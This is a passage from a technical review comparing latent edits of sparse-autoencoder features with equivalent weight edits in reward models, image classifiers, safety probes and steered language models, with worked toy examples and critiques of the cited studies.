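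For the editing experiment, they used pairs of answers from the safety part of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, to find the feature whose activity was most strongly associated with the safer answers. They multiplied its weight by a constant, whose value they do not report, and graded the answers in another test, RewardBench 2. The target set was the preferred answers to that test's safety questions, and the complement was everything else, including the rejected answers to the same questions. The grades of the target set shifted clearly upwards, while the distribution of grades in the complement hardly changed.

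Much of this result follows from the algebra of scaling, though Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence that the features give precise control over the reward model. Multiplying weight w_i by k changes an answer's grade by (k − 1) × w_i × z_i, so only the grades of answers on which the feature is active can change, and none can fall if the weight is positive and k is greater than 1. The researchers could have calculated both distributions from the old grades and the values of this one latent, without editing anything. Multiplying the latent by k after the TopK step would have given the same grades. Before that step, a larger value could push another feature out of the active set.

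Zhang and colleagues partly attribute the selectivity to the feature directions being nearly orthogonal. The linear head doesn't require this, because changing one weight doesn't affect the other terms, whatever the directions are.

They did discover where the feature is active. They chose it using one test, and on another test it was active on many safe answers and had little effect elsewhere. The formula doesn't guarantee this result, and a badly chosen feature would have failed. The result tells us about the SAE and the method of choosing features, and would be just as useful to someone who prefers latent edits.

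A reward model's main job is to compare answers, and the distributions show little about how the edit affects those comparisons. The edit changes the gap between a chosen and a rejected answer by (k − 1) × w_i × (z_chosen − z_rejected). If the feature is equally active on both, both grades rise by the same amount and the comparison stays the same. The rejected safety answers are only one part of a large complement, so a shift among them could be hard to see. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the edited model prefers the safer answer, which would be a more direct test.

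The feature names also call for some caution. One feature with a positive weight is labeled "Ethical considerations", but one of the texts that activate it is a polite closing line inviting further questions. Raising this weight to reward ethical answers would also reward polite endings.

The linear head didn't make the reward model less accurate. Before any edit, the largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, the highest overall score in the comparison that Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. The next best model, with 27 billion parameters, scored 72.5. When the researchers replaced SARM's pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the score fell to 68.4. Pretraining the SAE therefore helped the model grade answers, but these scores don't measure whether the SAE's features are good ones to edit.

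In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) also built a reward model from an SAE, but theirs is harder to edit. They selected 128 features that are active more often on preferred answers and 128 that are active more often on rejected ones. They then projected the raw activation onto each feature's decoder direction instead of using the latent values. A small neural network with 512 hidden units turns these 256 numbers into a grade, so no feature has a single readout weight. The numbers are also rarely exactly zero, so scaling one of them would affect the grade of nearly every answer.

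In exchange, the reward model became slightly more accurate. It chose the better answer in 94.4% of pairs on the SafeRLHF safety test, compared with 92.4% when Liu and colleagues used the SAE latents as input. Using random directions as input gave 93.0%, also higher than the latents. A reward model can therefore grade answers well from inputs that have no particular meaning, so its accuracy is weak evidence that its features are labeled correctly.

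### SALVE and the suppression of "church"

Flovik developed SALVE for classifiers whose final layer reads raw activations. The main experiments use ResNet-18, an image network that Flovik fine-tuned to recognise ten classes, including churches and golf balls. Its final layer reads an activation with 512 entries, and Flovik trained an SAE on these activations. To edit feature l, SALVE changes the final layer's weights by the rule

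w′_ij = w_ij × max(0, 1 ± α|c_j|)

Here w_ij is the weight on activation entry j for class i, c_j is entry j of the feature's decoder direction, and α sets the strength of the edit. A plus sign enhances the feature and a minus sign suppresses it. The maximum sets a weight to zero if the edit would otherwise change its sign.

This rule is not the same as scaling the feature. Suppose the activation has two entries, the decoder direction is (1, −1), and a class has the weights (1, 1). The feature's effective weight is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so scaling the feature has no effect on this class. But suppressing the feature with the rule at α = 0.5 halves both weights, so the score of an image with activation (2, 2) falls from 4 to 2. The rule uses the absolute value of c_j, which removes the signs that made the two contributions cancel.

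Choosing α more carefully doesn't solve the problem. In the earlier example, the probe has weights (1, 2), the decoder direction is (0, 1) and the encoder computes −0.5·h₁ + h₂ − 0.5. For the activation (1, 2), halving the feature lowers the score from 5 to 4, and so does SALVE with α = 0.25. For the activation (3, 1), the latent is −1, which SALVE's linear encoder allows. Halving the feature then raises the score from 5 to 6, while SALVE lowers it to 4.5. Because the encoder is linear, the exact folding formula would have matched the feature edit on every image.

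SALVE's weight edit is exactly equivalent to a latent edit if the raw activation entries are treated as the latents. The factor max(0, 1 ± α|c_j|) is the same for every class, so the edit gives the same scores as multiplying entry j of the activation by that factor. Because many features share these entries, SALVE's edit, unlike SARM's, can change the score of an input on which the chosen feature is inactive. How selective the edit is must therefore be measured by experiment.

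Suppressing a feature was quite selective in Flovik's experiments. The network labelled a picture containing both a church and a golf ball as a church. Either suppressing the church feature or enhancing the golf-ball feature changed the label to golf ball. On the test images, suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy for churches to almost zero with little effect on the other nine classes. Flovik also trained ten SAEs from different random starting points. They learned different features, but the suppression results were nearly identical. How the image network was trained mattered more, because suppression was less effective for some classes when the network was trained with large batches.

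Flovik compared SALVE with two other edits. The first is a rank-one edit, which adds to the weight matrix the product of a column vector and a row vector. It adapts ROME, a method for changing facts in language models. Flovik took the activation k of one church image and chose the scores v* that the image should get, with the church score set to −10. The new weights are

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

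so the church score falls most for images whose activations resemble k. The second is activation steering, which subtracts a multiple of the church feature's decoder direction from every activation. Both methods also reduced accuracy for churches to almost zero and left the other classes largely unaffected.

Flovik argues that SALVE is still preferable to steering because it changes the weights permanently and adds no computation when the classifier runs. But in ResNet-18, steering acts just before the linear layer, so an engineer could make it permanent by changing that layer's ten biases. The folding formula for scaling a feature also gives a permanent edit. When applied to all classes at once, it makes a rank-one change to the weight matrix, like the ROME adaptation.

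Suppressing a whole class is also an easy test. Lowering the bias for "church" until the model never predicts that class would reduce accuracy on churches to zero without changing any correct prediction of another class. This edit needs no SAE, so success on the test is weak evidence that an edit has isolated the right feature. Editing a feature that several classes share, such as a "tower" feature that Flovik also edits, is a harder test.

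On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, strongly suppressing a feature with SALVE caused more errors in other classes. Steering with the same feature gave almost the same pattern. Flovik concludes that the quality of the SAE matters more than the choice of editing method, which fits the results on both datasets.

### How strongly a class depends on a feature

SALVE also provides a measure of how hard it is to suppress a class, called the critical threshold or α_crit. For a given image, it is the smallest α at which the score of class i, without its bias, reaches zero. With activation x, this score is

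s_i(α) = Σ_j w_ij × max(0, 1 − α|c_j|) × x_j

As long as α is small enough that no weight has reached zero, the maximum can be left out. The score then becomes

s_i(α) = s_i − α·R_i, where R_i = Σ_j |c_j|·w_ij·x_j

Here s_i is the score before the edit, and R_i is the rate at which the score falls as α rises. Setting the result to zero gives the estimate

α_crit ≈ s_i / R_i

Flovik uses it only for images where both s_i and R_i are positive, and also calculates the exact threshold numerically. A low threshold means much of the evidence for the class comes from activation entries where the feature's decoder direction is large.

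Flovik defines α_crit as the point where the whole class score reaches zero, including the parts from other features, but describes it as the point where the feature's evidence for the class is entirely suppressed. α_crit therefore measures how easily the SALVE rule can suppress the class, which is related to the feature's contribution but not equal to it.

For ResNet-18, the estimate was close to the exact threshold, but for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 it was much too low. The estimate differs from the exact threshold only in the cut-off at zero. Flovik suggests that the error may arise because vision transformers have curved, nonlinear representations, but α_crit is calculated from a fixed activation and a linear final layer, and the network's earlier layers don't enter into the calculation.

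A small example shows how the cut-off causes the error. Suppose three activation entries contribute 3, 2 and −1 to a class's score, for a total of 4, and have |c_j| values of 1, 0.25 and 0.1. Then R_i is 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 3.4, and the estimated threshold is 4 / 3.4, or about 1.18. But the first contribution reaches zero at α = 1 and stays there. In the formula behind the estimate, it becomes negative, so the estimated score falls faster than the actual score. With the cut-off, the score reaches zero only at α = 2.5, where the other two contributions are 0.75 and −0.75.

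Flovik's check supports this explanation. At the exact thresholds, most values of 1 − α|c_j| were positive for ResNet-18, so few weights had reached zero, but many were negative for the vision transformer. Flovik describes the estimate as a lower bound, which is true if the weights that reach zero belong to positive contributions, as in the example. If a weight with a negative contribution reaches zero first, the estimate can be too high.

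The vision transformer also often changed its prediction well before α reached the exact threshold. A prediction changes as soon as another class has a higher score, which can happen while the original class's score is still far from zero. Flovik's suggestion that vision transformers give less decisive scores could explain this gap, though nonlinearity can't explain the other gap.

### Do latent edits move the decision boundary?

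Flovik prefers permanent weight edits, which raises the question of whether latent edits change a classifier in a lesser sense. Kim and Do (2025) write in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* that editing latents does not change the decision boundaries, which separate the inputs a classifier puts in one class from those it puts in another.

Their method starts from a class vector, which is a class's average activation after fine-tuning minus its average activation before. To make a classifier forget a class, they add −1.5 times the class vector to the activation just before the classification head. They do this only if the activation's cosine similarity to the class's average is above 0.5. This gate is meant to protect the other classes.

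Kim and Do's alternative, which they call weight-space mapping, is to train a small part of the encoder to produce the shifted activations by itself. In effect, this makes the latent edit permanent. It changes weights in the encoder but not the readout weights.

A feature edit can move the decision boundary of the whole classifier, edit included, without changing the threshold in its final step. Suppose a classifier flags every input whose activation is above 2, and an edit first subtracts 1 from the activation. The final step still compares a number with 2, but an input now needs an original activation above 3 to be flagged, so inputs with original activations between 2 and 3 change class. With a linear head and no gate, a change of bias would produce exactly the same shift.

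With the gate, the edited classifier has two sets of biases, one for activations that resemble the class and one for all others. Its boundary can jump where the gate switches on. In general, no single set of linear weights can reproduce that jump, so the latent edit can do more here than an edit to the readout weights.

The results of Kim and Do also contradict a literal reading of their claim. An edit that left the whole classifier's boundaries unchanged couldn't change any prediction. Yet their latent edit reduced a vision transformer's accuracy on a digit that it was meant to forget from 99.9% to 0%. The permanent version did the same, and neither was better throughout:

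| Classifier and data | Forgotten class, latent edit | Forgotten class, permanent edit | Other classes, latent edit | Other classes, permanent edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, handwritten digits | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 96.2% |
| ViT-B/16, satellite images | 28.2% | 10.0% | 94.6% | 90.7% |
| ResNet50, handwritten digits | 11.5% | 0.0% | 84.2% | 99.1% |
| BERT, newsgroup posts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 63.8% |

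A good edit gives low accuracy on the forgotten class and high accuracy on the others. The latent edit did less damage to the other classes on the vision transformer, but the permanent edit did less on ResNet50 and the language model BERT. In two further tests, with objects in snow and objects with misleading text written on them, the permanent edit matched or outperformed the latent edit on all three vision transformers.

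Kim and Do are right about the stored weights, which the latent edit doesn't change. The edit exists only in the extra code that computes the similarity and adds the vector. Anyone who loads the weights without that code gets the original classifier, which still recognises the class the edit was meant to remove.

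## What changes when the classifier is nonlinear

All the equalities derived so far still hold when a sigmoid is applied to the output. If a latent edit and a weight edit give the same score, they also give the same probability, because the sigmoid is a fixed function of the score. The equalities can fail when there is a nonlinearity between the latents and the score, as in detectors that end in a small neural network, or when an engineer edits a language model several layers before its output.

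With a softmax, which turns the scores of competing classes into probabilities that add up to 1, two edits that produce the same scores also produce the same probabilities. But the probabilities are a poor guide to an edit's effect. Suppose three classes score 3, 1 and −2, and each unit of an edit adds 0, 1 and 2 to them. The second class's score rises linearly, but its probability rises from 0.12 to 0.45 after 2.5 units and drops to 0.05 after 6, because the third class has overtaken it. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that most next-word probabilities rise and then fall like this in a simplified language model whose scores are linear in the steering strength. They saw the same pattern when they steered real models.

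### The equality moves to the first layer

The simplest nonlinear head has one hidden layer:

score = a·ReLU(Vz + c) + b

The matrix V has a row for each hidden unit and a column for each latent. Multiplying latent i by k changes the product Vz exactly as multiplying column i of V by k does. The hidden units receive the same inputs either way, so the scores agree for every message. This holds no matter what comes after V, whether a ReLU or ten more layers.

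The other edits carry over by Zhu and Khalili's rule for a layer. Adding δ to latent i is equal to adding δ times column i to c. Clamping the latent at t is equal to setting its column to zero and adding t times the original column to c.

Goodfire's random forest has no readout weights, but editing a latent can still be equivalent to editing the classifier. Each step in a decision tree compares one latent with a threshold, so doubling the latent has the same effect as halving every threshold for that latent. A step that checks whether the latent is above zero gives the same result after any positive scaling.

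The equality therefore holds whenever the classifier uses a latent only through adjustable parameters and the engineer changes all of them together. A linear classifier has one such parameter per latent. The reward model of Liu and colleagues has 512 per input, because its head has 512 hidden units. Doubling just one of these parameters, or one entry of a, is a different edit from doubling the latent.

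An additive edit, however, can now reorder the messages and change the AUROC. It shifts the inputs of the hidden units, and the ReLU passes on some of these shifts and blocks others.

### The gradient as a local weight

In a nonlinear head, a latent's influence on the score depends on the input, so no single number describes it. The closest substitute is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the latent increases from its value at a given input. For the head above, the gradient for latent i is the sum of a_j·V_ji over the active hidden units j. This is the latent's effective weight for that input, and it changes whenever a unit switches on or off.

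Take a head that flags mismatches, such as a reply much more hostile than the message it answers, or much less. With z₁ and z₂ as the hostility of the message and of the reply, the score is

f = |z₁ − z₂| − 0.5 = ReLU(z₁ − z₂) + ReLU(z₂ − z₁) − 0.5

At (1, 2) the score is 0.5 and only the second unit is active, so the effective weight of z₁ is −1. If z₁ rises by 2, the gradient predicts a change of −2. The true change is 0, because the new input is (3, 2) and z₁ and z₂ still differ by 1. At (2, 2) the score is −0.5, so doubling z₁ clears the flag, but tripling it brings the flag back.

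At (2, 1) the effective weight of z₁ is +1. The same feature counts against a flag for one input and in favour of it for another, so a list of "important features" with one sign each would be wrong for half the inputs this head might receive. The exact equality still holds. Tripling the first column of V, from (1, −1) to (3, −3), gives ReLU(3 − 2) + ReLU(−3 + 2) − 0.5 = 0.5 at the input (1, 2), the same as tripling z₁.

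With ReLU units, the gradient's prediction is exact until the edit switches a unit on or off. If a hidden unit's input is p and the latent's weight in that unit is v, the unit switches when the latent has changed by −p/v. In the example, p is −1 and v is 1 for the inactive unit, so the prediction holds until z₁ has risen by 1. Smooth nonlinearities have no such range, but the error shrinks with the square of the edit's size, so halving a small edit cuts the error to roughly a quarter. Running the head again on the edited latents avoids the approximation and usually takes very little compute.

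When the gradient changes sign between inputs, an edit can raise the target score on average and still lower it on many of them. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) defines the fraction of anti-steerable samples as the share of inputs on which adding a steering vector lowers the target score it was supposed to raise. For an additive edit in a linear classifier with a nonzero weight, that share is always 0% or 100%. Any value in between is a sign that the effective weight varies with the input.

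### Interactions

Effective weights also vary when a classifier multiplies latents together. In the toy harassment head, no choice of linear weights could halve the influence of an insult only when the message quotes it. A single interaction term can:

score = 2 × insult + threat − quotation − insult × quotation − 2

Message A, with an insult latent of 1.5 and a quotation latent of 1, now scores −1.5. The message with the milder insult of 0.5 scores −2.5. The conditional latent edit gave the same scores.

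The effective weight of the insult latent is now 2 − quotation. It is 2 for a message that quotes nothing and 1 for message A. If the quotation latent reached 3, the weight would be −1, and a worse insult would lower the harassment score. This effect is probably unintended, but a head trained mostly on messages with low quotation values could easily learn a term that produces it.

Interactions also mean that a team testing edits one at a time can't predict their combined effect by adding up the results. Halving message A's insult latent changes its score by −0.75, and removing the quotation latent changes it by +2.5. In a linear classifier, making both edits would change the score by +1.75. Here the change is +1, because the interaction adds its coefficient times the product of the changes in the two latents, which is (−1) × (−0.75) × (−1) = −0.75.

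Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, built safety probes of this type for real models. They start from a linear probe and add terms for pairs of activation entries, then triples, up to products of five. To keep the number of parameters manageable, they write the term of degree k as

Σ_r λ_r·(z·u_r)^k

with 64 vectors u_r for each degree. An activation entry therefore has one linear weight and 256 more in these vectors. Scaling the entry is equal to scaling all 257.

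Oldfield and colleagues then traced how pairs of entries affected the probe's "harmful" score for one prompt, which asked for instructions to make a nuclear bomb. The probe read activations from Gemma-3-27B. Entry 4830 raised the score by 0.005 when combined with entry 2483, and by the same amount with entry 4916, but lowered it by 0.002 with entry 1960. These amounts are tiny next to the total score of 18.11. They show that the entry's influence depends on what else is active, but not that its overall effective weight changes sign. The researchers note that the combinations are dense and hard for people to interpret, and suggest SAE features as a better starting point.

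The interactions improved accuracy only slightly in the main test. On prompts from the WildGuardMix safety dataset, the full polynomial probe outperformed the linear probe on all four language models, but by only 0.04 to 1.35 points of F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed cases and false alarms. For some categories of harmful prompts, the gain in accuracy reached 10% on some models. A team that cares about predictable edits may prefer the linear probe unless one of those categories matters to it.

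Oldfield and colleagues also run their probes as a cascade, which creates jumps in the score. The system computes the linear part first and stops if the probability is clearly low or high. Otherwise it adds the next term. Suppose it stops below a probability of 0.1. A prompt with a linear score of −2.5 has a probability of 0.08, so the linear score is final. If a latent edit raises this score to −2, the probability is 0.12 and the system adds the pairwise terms, which could move the score by much more than the edit did, and the gradient at the original input does not account for this change.

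### Saturation

A classifier can also stop responding to a feature that it depends on. Consider a head that needs either an insult or a threat but doesn't count the second one:

score = 1 − ReLU(1 − insult − threat)

If both latents are 1, the score is 1. Deleting either the insult or the threat leaves it at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0. The gradient with respect to each latent is 0 at the starting point, so a search for features with large effective weights would miss the only two features that matter. Ablating features one at a time would also miss them.

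Saturation is common when people steer language models. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) measures how much two ways of strengthening an intervention change the model's internal representations. Raising the scaling factor reached its full effect almost at once, while intervening in more layers increased the effect smoothly. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) likewise found that greater strength did not proportionally increase the gap between the scores of competing answers or how often steering moved the answer in the intended direction. An engineer who doubles a weak edit and sees little change can't conclude that the direction is irrelevant, because the edit may already have saturated.

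### Normalisation

Some classifiers divide the latents by their overall length before scoring them, so that long or intense inputs don't get high scores merely for being large. The score is then

w·z / |z|

where |z| is the square root of the sum of the squared latents. With w = (1, 1) and z = (3, 4), the score is 7/5 = 1.40. Tripling the first weight gives (9 + 4)/5 = 2.60. Tripling the first latent gives the same numerator, 13, but the length grows from 5 to 9.85, so the score falls to 1.32.

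The equality fails because the latent affects both the weighted sum and the length that divides it, while editing the weight changes only the sum. No fixed change to w can compensate, because the length changes by a different factor for each input. If the second latent were 0, tripling the first latent would leave the score unchanged, while tripling its weight would triple the score. The concept classifier of Shi and colleagues has the same problem, since it divides by the length of the image vector.

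The gradient is misleading here too. At (3, 4) the effective weight of the first latent is +0.03, so a small increase in that latent raises the score. The score peaks at 1.41 when both latents are 4, then declines towards 1 as the first latent keeps growing, whatever the second latent is. An engineer who wants the two edits to match can scale the latent after the division instead of before it. The normalised latents are 0.6 and 0.8, so tripling the first gives a score of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.60, the same as tripling the weight.

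Language models normalise their activations many times, including just before the final layer that scores the next word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, because of this, as a steering vector v is added more and more strongly at every position of the prompt, the final scores approach those the model would compute from the normalised v alone, and the prompt's influence shrinks to nothing. In their experiments, models steered very strongly towards "joy" gave high probability to words such as "happiness" and "laughter". The models' error on ordinary text at first rose with the square of the strength and then levelled off, as expected if the output no longer depends on the input.

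Xu and colleagues attributed the levelling-off they measured to activations leaving the region that later layers were trained on. Normalisation would also flatten the curve at high strengths, even if those layers had learned to handle every activation.

### Before the MLP, after it, or after the whole block

A steering edit usually enters a language model many layers before the output. In each layer, or block, attention combines information from different tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both add their results to the vector they received. The path that carries the original vector forward unchanged is called a skip connection.

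Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, ask when steering can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning in such a block. Most current models use a gated MLP, which computes

MLP(h) = W_d·(φ(W_g·h) ⊙ W_u·h)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and φ is a nonlinear function. The first factor acts as a gate that determines how much of the second gets through.

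With one hidden unit, a ReLU for φ, W_g = W_u = 1, W_d = 2 and h = 3, the output is 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. Doubling h gives 2 × 6 × 6 = 72, because h enters both factors. Doubling any one of the three weights gives only 36. Doubling both W_g and W_u has the same effect as doubling h.

Adila and colleagues compare the effects of small edits. Writing a_g for W_g·h, a_u for W_u·h, and m for the product φ(a_g) ⊙ a_u, a change Δh to the MLP's input changes its output by approximately

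W_d·[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_g·Δh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_u·Δh)]

The first term in the brackets is the effect through the gate, and the second is the effect through the other factor. Fine-tuning the three matrices changes the output by approximately

ΔW_d·m + W_d·[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g·h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u·h)]

The approximation is accurate only for small edits. In the small example, it predicts that raising h by 1% will add 0.36 to the output, and the actual increase is 0.362. It predicts that doubling h will add 36, but the actual increase is 54.

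The brackets have the same form, and the only additional term is ΔW_d·m, which comes from changing how strongly the MLP's hidden features m contribute to its output. Steering before the MLP doesn't change W_d, so it can't make a hidden feature affect the output if W_d gives that feature a weight of zero. The profanity latent in the harassment head had the same problem. Steering after the MLP can supply the missing term because it adds to the output directly.

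As Adila and colleagues write, the two expressions differ in form only by this term, but matching them is harder than that suggests. To reproduce a given fine-tuning update, a single Δh would have to satisfy both W_g·Δh = ΔW_g·h and W_u·Δh = ΔW_u·h. The hidden layer of an MLP is normally wider than the activation, so there are more equations than unknowns, and most updates have no exact solution. A weight update can, however, reproduce any linear steering edit Δh = A·h. Setting ΔW_g = W_g·A and ΔW_u = W_u·A gives exactly the same MLP output, for edits of any size.

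Steering after the MLP still misses whatever fine-tuning changed in attention. In a Llama model, the MLP's output had only 40% to 70% of the magnitude of the whole block's output, depending on the layer. Adila and colleagues therefore steer after the skip connection has rejoined the MLP's output, so an edit can act on everything the block passes on.

When a block has a skip connection, steering and fine-tuning produce different functions. Suppose the block computes x + F(x), where x arrives by the skip connection and F is the MLP. Fine-tuning only the last matrix of the MLP changes F but leaves the coefficient of x at 1, because the skip connection has no weight. Steering by multiplying the block's output scales both x and F(x).

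When x is a single number and F(x) = ReLU(x), the block's output x + F(x) is 2 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −1. Doubling F changes these outputs to 3 and −1, which no scaling of the output can do. Doubling the output gives 4 and −2, which can't be reached by scaling F because F(−1) = 0. Using both kinds of edit gives any combination of x and F(x). With more dimensions there is more room to separate the two, although this can require very large coefficients. Fine-tuning the inside of F might also help.

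### Equal accuracy with different edits

Adila and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by training steering edits for four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and comparing them with full fine-tuning on six tests of reasoning and comprehension. Averaged over the tests, the edits' accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning, though they had about 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the models. The gap was larger on some tests. On ListOps, a test of long nested calculations, Qwen 3 4B scored 74.0% with steering and 77.1% with fine-tuning.

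At every layer, Adila and colleagues multiplied the activation by a trained matrix of rank 8 and added the result to the activation. The shift therefore depends on the input, as it does after a weight edit, whereas the usual steering vector adds the same shift for every input. When they trained one fixed vector per layer instead, the average loss was between 1.7 and 4.7 percentage points. Their main result is thus stronger evidence for linear edits at every layer than for adding a constant.

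Two models with similar accuracy can also get different questions right, and they can behave differently on inputs that none of the six tests covers. Accuracy may be all that matters to a team that wants a model to do well on a known task, but it is only indirect evidence that a latent edit can replace a weight edit on every input.

Adila and colleagues also tried nonlinear edits, which did about as well as linear ones in the Qwen models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. They take this as support for their first-order analysis. The result shows that linear edits were flexible enough for the task, but the models' responses to those edits may still be strongly nonlinear.

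Training both kinds of edit together gave mixed results. Without a constraint, the two learned largely the same change, so the researchers forced them to act in perpendicular directions. Gemma-3-1B then reached 24.4% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 21.6% for steering alone and 23.8% for the larger of two LoRA weight edits. On Winogrande, a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns, Llama-3.2-1B reached 59.3% with the combination, compared with 64.3% for the larger LoRA edit. The theory that the two kinds of edit complement each other holds for the simplified block, but having more functions available doesn't ensure that training finds a better one.

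The researchers state several limits. The link between the two kinds of edit is local and may not hold for large changes. They steered after the block and at every layer at once, so the results don't fully separate the benefit of steering at that location from the benefit of steering at many layers. They also did not study side effects comprehensively.

### Turning a weight edit into a steering vector

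Kunda, Kurz and colleagues ran a more direct test in *First-Order Steering* (October 2026). They took a weight edit that works, translated it into steering vectors, and looked at what was lost. To build the edit, they trained a LoRA adapter for each of three styles: heavy analogies, bullet points, and archaic, elaborate language. The edit multiplies each adapter k by an adjustable strength s_k and adds the results to the model's weights.

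If s is the list of strengths, the activation at some layer becomes approximately

h(x) + J(x)·s

where column k of J(x) gives the rate at which the activation changes as dial k turns up from zero. This column is a steering vector, but it still depends on the prompt x. To get a fixed vector, Kunda and colleagues average J(x) over many prompts.

The translation makes two errors. The first comes from curvature: the activation may not change in a straight line as the dials turn. The error r(s) has the bound

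‖r(s)‖ ≤ ½ · Σ_i sup‖H_i‖ · ‖s‖²

Here H_i is the Hessian of activation entry i, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the dials, and "sup" is the largest value over dial settings between zero and the chosen strengths. The approximation is good when the Hessians are small and may be bad when they are large. The bound applies to the activation at one layer, not to the model's output text.

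The second error comes from averaging over prompts, and it can occur even when the classifier is linear. In the toy harassment head, halving the insult weight changes message A's score by −1.5 and message B's by −1. The constant version of the edit applies the average change, −1.25, to both messages, giving scores of −1.25 and −0.25 instead of the weight edit's −1.5 and 0. Kunda and colleagues bound the average squared error in J by L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two activations in the dataset and Q measures how fast J changes with the activation. In a linear head, the curvature error is zero but Q is not, because the effect of a weight edit depends on the latent that the weight multiplies.

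They tested every combination of the three styles, with 100 answers for each, and had trained classifiers check the answers for each style. In the most direct comparison, the same adapters acted either as weight edits or as steering vectors at all layers:

| Model | Style present, weight edit | Style present, steering vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% |
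| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% |

Translating the weight edit into steering vectors kept most of the effect in Qwen and lost more than half of it in the other two models. The loss was largest for analogies, which in Mistral appeared in 77.5% of the relevant answers with the weight edit and in 0.3% with steering. One likely reason is that the vectors describe the effect of a small change to the weights, but the test applied the full adapter. Another is that constructing an analogy depends on the topic of the question, and a fixed vector can't adjust to the topic. The figures aren't enough to determine how much each error contributed.

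With steering at only one layer, translated vectors from plain addition of the adapters produced the styles 42.6% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for the best steering method of another kind. Most of this advantage came from Qwen. On Gemma, the two methods were only half a percentage point apart.

Kunda and colleagues raised the average further, to 46.4%, with a method they call HeRD-Merging. It adds a correction to the weights for every combination of two or more styles, then adjusts the size of the corrections to keep the curvature low. The corrections have their own steering vectors, which serve as interaction terms to account for edits that don't add up. The method improved the result by 9.3 percentage points on Qwen and by 0.2 on Gemma. Because it changes both the curvature and the set of vectors, the gain doesn't prove that the Hessian bound was responsible.

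### The same vector as two kinds of edit

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, go the other way and turn steering vectors into weight edits. For each attention head and each MLP neuron, they add a rank-one matrix to the weights W with which this component writes its output:

W′ = W + λ·v̂·k̂ᵀ

The vector v̂ is the steering direction scaled to length 1. If h is the component's input, the edit adds λ(k̂·h)v̂ to its output. The size of the shift depends on h, whereas ordinary steering adds the same multiple of v̂ for every input. Sun and colleagues choose k̂ so that the shift is large when the component already writes strongly along v̂. They set λ to zero for components whose average output is only weakly aligned with v̂, so the edit can leave most of the model unchanged.

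They compared these edits with three steering methods on refusing harmful requests, preferring true answers, and shortening chains of reasoning. At the same performance on unrelated tasks, the weight edits beat the strongest steering method by 17.2%, 9.8% and 12.2%, respectively, though one steering method nearly matched them on refusals in Mistral-7B.

It would be a mistake to conclude that weight edits are better than latent edits. With Sun and colleagues' choice of k̂, which is Wᵀv̂ rescaled to length 1, the edited matrix can also be written as

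W′ = (I + c·v̂v̂ᵀ)·W, where c = λ / ‖Wᵀv̂‖

This edit multiplies the part of the component's output that lies along v̂ by 1 + c and leaves the rest unchanged. Doing the same multiplication while the model runs, without changing the weights, has the same effect. The edit is the amplification that Glass and colleagues describe, applied to one component at a time.

The experiment therefore compares selective scaling with adding a constant. Scaling has no effect on inputs for which the component's output along v̂ is zero, which could explain why it did less damage to unrelated tasks. But scaling can also move an output further from the intended behaviour. With c = 0.5, for example, an output of −4 along v̂ becomes −6.

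Sun and colleagues also tuned three settings for their edits and chose components individually, whereas one of the steering methods added vectors throughout the model and tuned only their strength. Adding constant vectors to the same heads and neurons would show how much of the lead came from the choice of components. Storing the edit in the weights is convenient but can't account for the difference in behaviour.

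## Classifiers that pool over tokens

A conversation can contain thousands of tokens, each with its own activation. A probe that judges the whole conversation has to combine these into one score, which is called pooling.

The simplest rule is to use only the last token. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last token's activation can depend on all the earlier tokens, so *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes it as a kind of summary of the text. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) object that this summary is compressed and filtered, and that pooling recovers information that no single token retains. If a probe uses only the last token, all the equalities for a linear classifier still hold, but editing the latents of any other token has no effect on the score.

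### Mean, max and softmax pooling

Suppose z_t is the list of latents at token t, T is the number of tokens, and s_t = w·z_t is the score of one token. McKenzie and colleagues tested three simple ways to combine these scores:

mean: score = (1/T)·Σ_t s_t + b

max: score = max_t s_t + b

softmax: score = Σ_t α_t·s_t + b, where α_t = exp(s_t/φ) / Σ_u exp(s_u/φ)

The softmax rule is a weighted average that gives more weight to tokens with higher scores. The constant φ determines how much more. As φ grows, the rule approaches the mean, and as φ shrinks to zero, it approaches the maximum.

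All three rules use the latents only through the token scores. Multiplying latent i by k at every token changes each s_t in the same way as multiplying w_i by k, so the two edits give the same result under all three. Adding δ to latent i at every token adds w_i·δ to every s_t. This leaves the softmax weights unchanged and adds w_i·δ to the final score under all three rules, which is again a change of bias.

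Both results depend on editing every token that the probe reads. Suppose a team adds δ only in the user's messages, but the probe averages over the whole conversation. If the user wrote m of the T tokens, the score changes by (m/T)·w_i·δ. The same edit has less effect when the model's replies are longer, so no fixed change of bias can reproduce it.

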